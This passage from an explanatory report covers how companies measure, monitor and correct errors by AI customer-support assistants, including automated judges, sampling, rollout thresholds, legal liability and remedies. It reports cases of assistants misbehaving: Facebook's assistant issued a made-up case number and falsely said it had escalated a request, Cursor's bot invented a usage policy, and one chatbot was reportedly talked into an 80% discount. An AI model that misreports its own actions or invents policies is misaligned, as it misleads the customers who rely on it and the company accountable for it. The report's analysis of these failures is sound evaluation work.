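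Reviewing the 872 unflagged drafts at two minutes each would take another 29 hours and catch about four errors, at almost $200 per error. The company could limit this review to subjects where errors are expensive. The eight unflagged errors probably include a disproportionate share of drafts that accurately copy outdated advice, because those drafts look fully supported. Workers should therefore review every draft that tells a customer to delete something, whether or not it is flagged.

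A better drafting model makes the checker's flags less useful. If only 10 drafts in 1,000 were faulty, the same checker would flag 107 drafts, and only 8 of those would be faulty.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Teams also estimate an overall error rate by having an automated judge grade many replies and counting those it marks as wrong. The result depends heavily on the judge. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that answers questions about a bank's referral program. Four judges with identical instructions found faults in 8.6%, 9.5%, 1.5% and 1.7% of the same assistant's answers. All four rated it better than another version of the assistant, so judges may be more useful for comparing versions than for measuring how often a version is wrong.

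Some of the disagreement is about what counts as support. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, includes a judge that required explicit wording in the source and did not accept a reasonable inference. A team can specify in the judge's instructions whether such inferences count.

Correctness is harder to judge than groundedness. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares an automated judge with human graders on an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average score for groundedness was 1.67 and the graders' was 1.63. For correctness, the judge's average was 1.44 and the graders' was 1.24, and the judge and graders agreed on individual answers only slightly more often than they would by chance.

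How often automated grades match people's also depends on what is being graded. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which they matched 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria and about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy. LinkedIn's judge, at 87%, was within the range for objective criteria.

Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people rated how comprehensive legal answers were. The AI judges agreed with one another far more than the people did, probably because they shared the same scoring habits, but their scores matched the people's consensus only weakly.

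Tuning a judge on human labels can help a lot. At Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, three analysts labelled support conversations and explained each decision. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues then used software to revise the judges' instructions to match (*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, 2026). One judge, which checked whether the AI assistant had handled card-delivery data properly, rose from 58% to 73% accuracy, so it was still wrong about one conversation in four. Another judge, with handwritten instructions, had scored worse than it would have by always giving the more common answer.

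The human labels need checking as well. Stoianov and colleagues reviewed 291 cases where their judge and the human graders disagreed. The judge had missed a real error in 103 of them. In 40, it had correctly flagged an omission that the graders overlooked, and in 70 the graders had marked errors that existed only because their screen garbled the currency symbols.

### Correcting a judge's error rate

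A team that knows how often its judge is wrong can correct for it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that amounts to this:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The backup company's checker flags 12.8% of drafts, so the true error rate is (12.8% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%), or 4%. Without the correction, the company would think its drafts were wrong about three times as often as they are.

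When errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The same 128 flags would imply an error rate of about 1.2% if the false-alarm rate were really 12%, and 6.7% if it were 8%. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within two percentage points, the company would need people to grade about 860 sound drafts.

Those grades may not carry over to a new model, because its errors could be easier or harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends justifying any use of one set of human grades for several models. It also recommends reporting how many replies people graded and the margin of error. A manager who sees only "96% accurate" on a dashboard lacks most of the information needed to interpret that figure.

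### Grading a random sample

People therefore need to grade a random sample of the replies that customers receive. If graders pick replies that look suspicious, they will overestimate the error rate and still miss errors in replies that look normal.

Stoianov and colleagues describe a careful way to measure errors. Their graders had to pass an exam first and did not know which system had handled each conversation. An error counted if at least three of five graders put it in the same category. They found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 randomly chosen stretches of conversation, with an uncertainty range of 0.3% to 1.6%, against a limit of 5% that the company had set before launch. In later monitoring, graders found errors of any kind in 12% of 13,615 consultations, so a team needs to state which errors its headline figure includes.

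Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen replies is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch recommends the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A support team that finds no errors in 300 replies could still have an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 10 wrong answers a week at the backup company.

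The rule assumes that the graders would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. A grader who compares the reply with the version 4 page will pass the advice to delete the cache folder every time. Graders need to check replies against the current product and, when instructions are risky, try the steps.

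A purely random sample contains few of the most dangerous tickets. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 weekly tickets involve deletion, lost files or account access. Over four weeks, a random sample of 200 replies would include about 10 of them. The company could instead grade 100 of the 200 risky replies from those weeks and 100 of the other 3,800.

Suppose the graders find 4 faulty replies in the first group and 2 in the second. (All these figures are invented.) The estimate is then about 8 faulty replies among the risky tickets and 76 among the ordinary ones, or 84 in 4,000, an error rate of 2.1%. Dividing 6 by 200 would give 3%, which is too high because risky tickets are overrepresented in the sample. Even the 2.1% is rough because the graders found so few errors, and the true rate among ordinary replies could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Grading would take about 12 hours a week at 14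 minutes per reply, so a small team may have to combine several months of results.

### Closed tickets, ratings and silence

Most support dashboards show figures that are easier to collect than expert grades. Stoianov and colleagues compared several of these figures with expert grades in an eight-day trial that randomly assigned customers to a new AI assistant or an older scripted chatbot.

| Measure | Older chatbot | New AI assistant |
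|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Conversations with an error, according to experts | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average customer rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Share of conversations rated | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Repeat contacts within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contacts within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |

The number of errors experts found fell by almost two thirds, but customer ratings didn't improve. Ratings fell slightly, which could be due to chance, and only about one customer in ten gave one. If ratings can fail to reflect an improvement this large, they can presumably fail to reflect a deterioration too.

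Closing a ticket without human help doesn't necessarily mean the customer's problem was solved. Companies that sell AI assistants often count a conversation as a success when the customer stops replying. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation resolved by its AI assistant, Fin. If a customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer, that counts as an "assumed resolution". According to Intercom's pricing page, this includes customers who leave in frustration, unless the software detects the frustration and passes them to a person.

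Vendors can also change how they define a resolution. Zendesk, another maker of support software, now distinguishes "contained" from "verified" resolutions and bills only for verified ones. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, a company's rate of automated resolutions may rise because the new figure includes both. The rate could therefore rise even if the answers stayed the same.

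Repeat contacts show that a customer whose silence suggested satisfaction still had a problem. The count depends heavily on which contacts a team includes. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. But Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, pointed out that a customer may open a new conversation, and asked the company to count those too. Intercom marked the request as released the following month. A later forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), raises the case of a customer who gets an answer in a chat and then returns through another channel. To catch these cases, a team has to match contacts by customer and subject across chat, email and phone.

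The time limit also matters. In Stoianov and colleagues' trial, the new assistant's advantage fell from 5.2 percentage points after 48 hours to 2.9 after five days, so some customers may have come back later. A two-day limit is fine for a password reset, but the backup company should use a limit of at least a month for advice about deleting files.

### A fixed test set

Before changing anything, a team should run the AI assistant on a fixed set of past tickets with expert-checked answers. The set should include ordinary questions, risky ones, questions whose answers depend on the version, and questions the assistant should decline. Whenever a serious error gets through, the team should add that ticket to the set.

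The team should rerun the whole set after any change to the model, the instructions or the documents. At Nubank, GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's details before replying without being told to, but the newer GPT-5 unexpectedly skipped the lookup. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by adding one instruction, after which GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on almost every check, though its replies were wordier.

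When the product changes, the expected answers in the test set may become wrong too. The backup company's test set might have listed "delete the cache folder" as the right answer to the sync question. From the day version 5 came out, that reply would have been dangerous but still scored as correct. Whoever is responsible for a help article should also be responsible for the test answers based on it.

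If a team keeps adjusting its instructions until the results on the test set look good, the score will overstate how well the system performs. Stoianov and colleagues therefore kept a second set of 500 conversations, from two weeks later, to test their final versions. The judge flagged 7.1% of the assistant's answers there, compared with 8.6% on the original set, so the good result also held on new conversations.

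Live results can still differ from test results. Nubank's versions with fewer failures in testing generally got better customer scores. But Stoianov and colleagues also built a version that imitated the style of good staff replies, and a judge preferred its answers in 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. In live use, this version closed 78.6% of conversations, compared with 84.4% for the one they chose, and made critical errors three times as often.

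### Gradual rollout

Nubank first uses a new version in 1% to 5% of conversations. Before expanding it, the bank monitors customer satisfaction, hand-overs, errors and the share of requests resolved without a person. Starting small limits the damage if the tests missed something. The bank has many thousands of conversations a day, so it can learn a lot from 1% of them.

At the backup company, 1% would be 10 replies a week, so collecting 300 would take 30 weeks. A small team can instead run the new version in draft mode, or have it answer every ticket without sending the replies, and grade those replies. Automatic mode can then start with one low-risk question type.

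### When to change modes or switch off

Borovkov and colleagues set separate limits for each group of questions. Their software acts alone only when its confidence is above a threshold chosen so that workers would accept, for example, at least 90% of its important actions. If customers return too often, satisfaction falls or workers have to correct too many sessions, the software puts that group back in draft mode. It then collects new corrections, retrains and resets the threshold. A person approves the final step of each session before automatic mode resumes. Groups with too few examples stay in draft mode.

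Workers' corrections are a noisy measure of errors, though. The researchers analysed 9,370 rejected suggestions and attributed 37% of the rejections to personal preference or optional steps. A team that treats every rejection as an error could keep a good system in draft mode longer than necessary.

The backup company could use rules like these for each question type. The numbers are invented, and the company should choose its own before looking at the results.

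| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Draft mode to automatic mode | At most 3 material errors in 300 graded replies, and no realistic error would do lasting harm |
| Automatic mode back to draft mode | 3 material errors in the latest 100 graded replies, a clear rise in repeat contacts, or a product change that affects the answer |
| Off | Any reply that could destroy files or expose an account |
| On again | Someone has found and fixed the cause, and the AI assistant has passed the full test set |

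Requiring 300 replies without a single error would be too strict for password resets. With a true error rate of 0.5%, password resets would pass only 22% of the time, even though the cost rule favors sending them unreviewed at a much higher error rate. Allowing three errors raises their chance of passing to 93%, while a question type with a 4% error rate would almost never pass. For each 100 graded replies, the second rule would have about a 1% chance of returning password resets to draft mode by chance alone, and about a 77% chance of catching a question type whose error rate had risen to 4%.

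A single dangerous reply should trigger the switch immediately, and the support worker on duty should be able to use it without asking a manager. The company can also use the switch before a planned product change. It knew the release date of version 5, and all its grades for sync replies came from version 4, so it could have put sync questions back in draft mode the day before the release.

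## When a wrong answer reaches the customer

Switching off an AI assistant prevents new errors, but it doesn't help customers who already have a wrong answer. Some will have acted on it, and the company may owe them money. Few such cases are well documented, and those few tend to involve an unusually persistent customer.

### Cursor's invented rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. One user asked support about it and got an email signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

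Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that no such rule existed and that software had written the email. The user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, where many programmers read it, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company that makes Cursor, wrote on Reddit that the answer was wrong and apologized. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. It also fixed the logouts, which seem to have come from a timing fault on slow connections.

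The invented rule probably did more harm than the fault. Customers will often wait for a repair, but a rule against using two computers is a reason to leave. The rule also made the fault look like normal behaviour, so customers who believed it had no reason to report the problem again. It isn't publicly known how many customers got the same explanation or how many left because of it.

### Air Canada's refund advice

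In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline stated that the discount did not apply after the trip. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

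Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

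Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

### Two cases from 2026

Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, was raising the price of 48 rolls from $66 to $69.50. Its email to one customer said the new price was for 24 rolls, which would have more than doubled the price per roll. When the customer wrote back to check, the company's AI assistant confirmed the wrong figure and apologized for "unclear messaging", according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*.

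Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the company shut down the assistant, sent the customer a correction and fixed the cause. Both accounts rely on the business site SmartCompany, but the company confirmed the typing error and the shutdown, so the main facts are fairly certain. The assistant may simply have treated the company's own email as reliable.

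In the other case, Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes outdoor videos, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name to get paid. He told the television station KIRO 7 that he exchanged dozens of messages with Facebook's AI assistant without reaching a person. The assistant told him it was escalating his request and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had made this up, it replied that it had generated a fake number and had not created a ticket.

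That admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can generate agreement with a leading question as easily as a made-up case number. Only Meta, which owns Facebook, could check whether a ticket existed, and it did not answer the station's three requests for comment. The name problem went away about a month after it began, while KIRO 7 was interviewing Fisk Bennett.

*Generative AI customer service creates a control problem*, an article by the technology firm Okoone, lists two other examples, failures at Anthropic and in "Scottish government systems", but neither concerns support answers. The Anthropic cases were a mistaken account closure and an automatic reply to security researchers. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Scottish errors came from ChatGPT, Grok and three other public AI services, which the think tank Demos tested before the 2026 Scottish election.

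### Errors that nobody reports

Nobody knows how many wrong answers never become public. The customers in these cases had advantages most people lack. Moffatt kept a screenshot and spent 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars. Fisk Bennett has more than 100,000 subscribers on YouTube. Cursor's customers are programmers, who were well placed to doubt the explanation they got.

Strange errors are also much more likely to make the news than ordinary ones, such as a wrong menu path. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) discusses one of the best-known cases of 2026, which involved an Australian supermarket's assistant.

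A company can estimate how many errors go unreported by comparing complaints with a graded random sample of replies. Suppose graders at the invented backup company estimate that 20 faulty replies reach customers each week, and three customers a week complain of a wrong answer. About 17 of the 20 errors then go unreported. The estimate's accuracy depends on the sample, but a low number of complaints would be far more misleading on its own.

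### Who answers for a wrong reply

Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, also called negligent misstatement, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and that causes them a loss. The tribunal listed five things a customer has to show. The last column applies them to a customer of the backup company who followed the version 4 advice while using version 5.

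| What the customer must show | Air Canada | The backup company |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed the customer care | It was selling Moffatt a service | The customer pays for its service |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline gave no discount after travel | Deleting the cache folder can destroy files |
| The company was careless | It did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | It changed what the folder holds and left the old advice in use |
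| The customer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website over another | The customer has no reason to suspect the folder |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full fare | The files are gone |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. It also held that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another, so the chatbot's link to the right page did not protect Air Canada. A citation at the end of an AI-written reply may not protect a support team either.

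The award was meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. It consisted of $650.88 for the difference between the fares, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The amounts listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so the tribunal seems to have made two $10 arithmetic errors.) Lost files such as family photos would be harder to value than a fare because they may have no market price.

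The decision has limited value as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats it as a small step from earlier rulings on automated tools. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not supply them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether such terms could have protected it. A software company with a well-drafted limit on its liability for lost data might do better.

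Lawyers still start from this case. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) traces companies' legal exposure back to it, and *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026), an article on South African law, begins with it. That suggests there is still no weightier ruling on a company's own support chatbot.

Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* summarizes a 2026 New South Wales ruling against a company that relied on AI. The fireworks company asked ChatGPT how to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of its stock. A day before the deadline, it sent its application to the address ChatGPT supplied, which did not exist. The state's Industrial Relations Commission refused to accept the application or allow more time. The company will lose the fireworks and pay an estimated $100,000 or more for their destruction.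 The case differs from one in which a company's own AI assistant, which represents the company, gives a customer a wrong answer, because ChatGPT did not represent the Commission.

Apparent authority is another possible basis for a claim. It can bind a company to a promise made by someone without permission, if the company led customers to believe that person had it. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that the doctrine should cover chatbots, because companies choose to present them as official support and customers can't see their limits. Hinojosa also rejects the objection that this would discourage innovation, since the alternative is to make customers pay for the company's experiments.

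The argument is strongest for ordinary promises, such as a refund or an extended warranty, and weaker if the customer had good reason to doubt the promise. Hinojosa's main example is a Reddit post about a small British shop, where a customer reportedly spent an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that also withdrew its chatbot's offer. For bad technical advice, such as an instruction to delete a folder, negligent misstatement fits better because the customer wants compensation for a loss.

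Consumer law can apply even when a company took care. Australian law, for example, bans misleading conduct in business whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone. A rule like this could cover a false price confirmation such as the one from Who Gives A Crap. Customers can complain to a public authority instead of suing, as Fisk Bennett did by writing to Washington State's attorney general.

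### Telling customers that it is AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*). It requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The notice has to be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The provider is usually the company that makes the software, but a company that builds an assistant for its own customers is a provider too.

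An AI-written email signed "Sam" would probably break this rule if it went to a customer in the EU today with nothing to show that AI wrote it. In draft mode, the customer is dealing with a person, so the rule probably doesn't apply.

The right to reach a person is patchier. Mitchell mentions a bill proposed in California in early 2025 that would require companies to provide human customer service within five minutes. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and hosting services to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. This rule would probably cover a company that stores customers' backups. Elsewhere, customers often have to find workarounds, and KIRO 7 advises viewers to threaten to cancel or to raise a billing dispute.

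### How customers react to wrong advice

Nordqvist also describes an experiment that Sayyed Khawar Abbas and two colleagues published in August 2026. Each of 590 people from 15 European countries read a short story in which an AI shopping assistant recommended a product, either accurately or using made-up information. People who read about the wrong advice averaged 4.48 on a measure of how badly the assistant had failed their expectations, compared with 2.18 for the rest.

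The participants' disappointment is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that showing a notice about the system to some participants, chosen at random, did not significantly reduce their disappointment. A label on an AI-written reply may satisfy the law and still do little for a customer who gets bad advice.

People whose trust fell more were also less inclined to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and more inclined to warn others. Once the researchers accounted for this change in trust, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on those intentions. This fits the idea that wrong answers lose customers by lowering their trust, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not vary trust independently.

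Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 25 shoppers who had encountered wrong AI output, and they generally found apologies and broad explanations less useful than changes that would prevent another false answer. Nobody has tested these two kinds of response against each other here. The experiment's participants were online volunteers reacting to a story, and real losses may provoke stronger reactions. *AI hallucinations in tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) found that people became even less willing to follow AI travel advice when an error had bad consequences.

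### Repairing the damage

Repairing a wrong answer takes six steps: stop sending the answer, find everyone who received it, correct it, remedy any losses, fix the source and add a test. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that about 80 of the backup company's customers have received the version 4 advice over four weeks when one reports missing photos. Using the example's invented figures for lost data, eight of the 80 stand to lose $5,000 each, or $40,000 in total.

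The support worker on duty should stop the answer at once by switching off AI replies about syncing and removing the version 4 page from the search. Someone should then ask the assistant about the problem in several ways, because it may still find the advice in old tickets. The team also has to delete any saved replies and drafts awaiting review that contain the same instruction.

Finding the 80 customers takes more care because the model words each reply differently. The team should search its records for the cited article as well as for phrases like "cache folder". This works only if the company has kept each reply with the passages it was based on. heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* describes a man who lost $500 after Meta's assistant misled him. Meta told a Canadian broadcaster that it couldn't verify the false information.

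The search should include replies that support workers wrote from the same page, and customers whose records list version 4, even though those records may be out of date. Some people will have found the page without contacting support, so the company also needs a public warning on its website and, if possible, in the program.

The correction should go first to the customers who got the advice most recently, since they are the least likely to have followed it yet. It might read:

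> On Tuesday we told you to delete the backup program's cache folder. That advice was wrong. In version 5, the folder can hold files that haven't uploaded yet, and deleting it deletes them. If you still have the folder, please leave it where it is. If you have deleted it, don't empty your computer's trash, and don't reuse any memory card the files came from. Please reply or call us today, even if nothing seems to be missing. We will help you get your files back, and we will pay for a recovery service if you need one.

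The message states the error first and doesn't blame the software. A company may want a lawyer to read it first, but each day of delay gives more customers time to delete the folder or empty the trash. The next step depends on what the customer has already done.

| The customer's situation | What the support worker does |
|---|---|
| Hasn't deleted the folder | Gives the version 5 instructions for restarting uploads |
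| Deleted it, but it is still in the trash | Helps restore it to a separate location so that it can't overwrite newer files, then checks that everything uploads |
| Emptied the trash, but has the originals | Helps add the originals to the backup again |
| Emptied the trash and cleared the camera's memory card | Asks the customer to stop using the card and the computer, and arranges professional recovery |
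| Doesn't reply | Calls, then tries again a few days later |

The message mentions memory cards because photos on a cleared card can often be recovered until new ones overwrite them. Contacting all 80 customers, at 20 minutes each, would cost about $720 in staff time, so it would be worth doing even if it saved only one customer's files.

When recovery fails, the company should try to put the customer where they would have been without the bad advice. The tribunal applied this principle in the Air Canada case, and it is a reasonable guide even where it isn't binding. It could mean paying for the failed recovery attempt and for replacing what can be replaced, and compensating the customer for what can't. A coupon worth much less than the loss is likely to annoy people. Air Canada offered a coupon, and the case still went to the tribunal.

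How to fix the source depends on where the error came from. The backup company needs to add the missing version labels to the old page, and customers' own words, such as "stopped syncing", to the version 5 article. Cursor's assistant invented its answer, so the fix would be to write an article about the logout fault and instruct the assistant never to state a policy without a source. At Who Gives A Crap, both the email and the AI's reply contained errors. Old pages can also mislead a company's own engineers. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website crashed after an AI agent took inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki.

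The backup company's developers should also consider changing the program so that deleting the cache folder can't destroy the only copy of a file. This would protect customers who find the old advice on a forum, where the company can't correct it.

Finally, the team should add the ticket to its test set in several wordings and correct the expected answer. CXM suggests also testing what an assistant does when a customer disputes its answer. The assistant should check the source again or pass the conversation to a person instead of repeating itself. One test could have the customer ask, "Are you sure I won't lose anything?"

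The company should write to all 80 customers again after a month, because some of them won't yet have looked for the files they lost.
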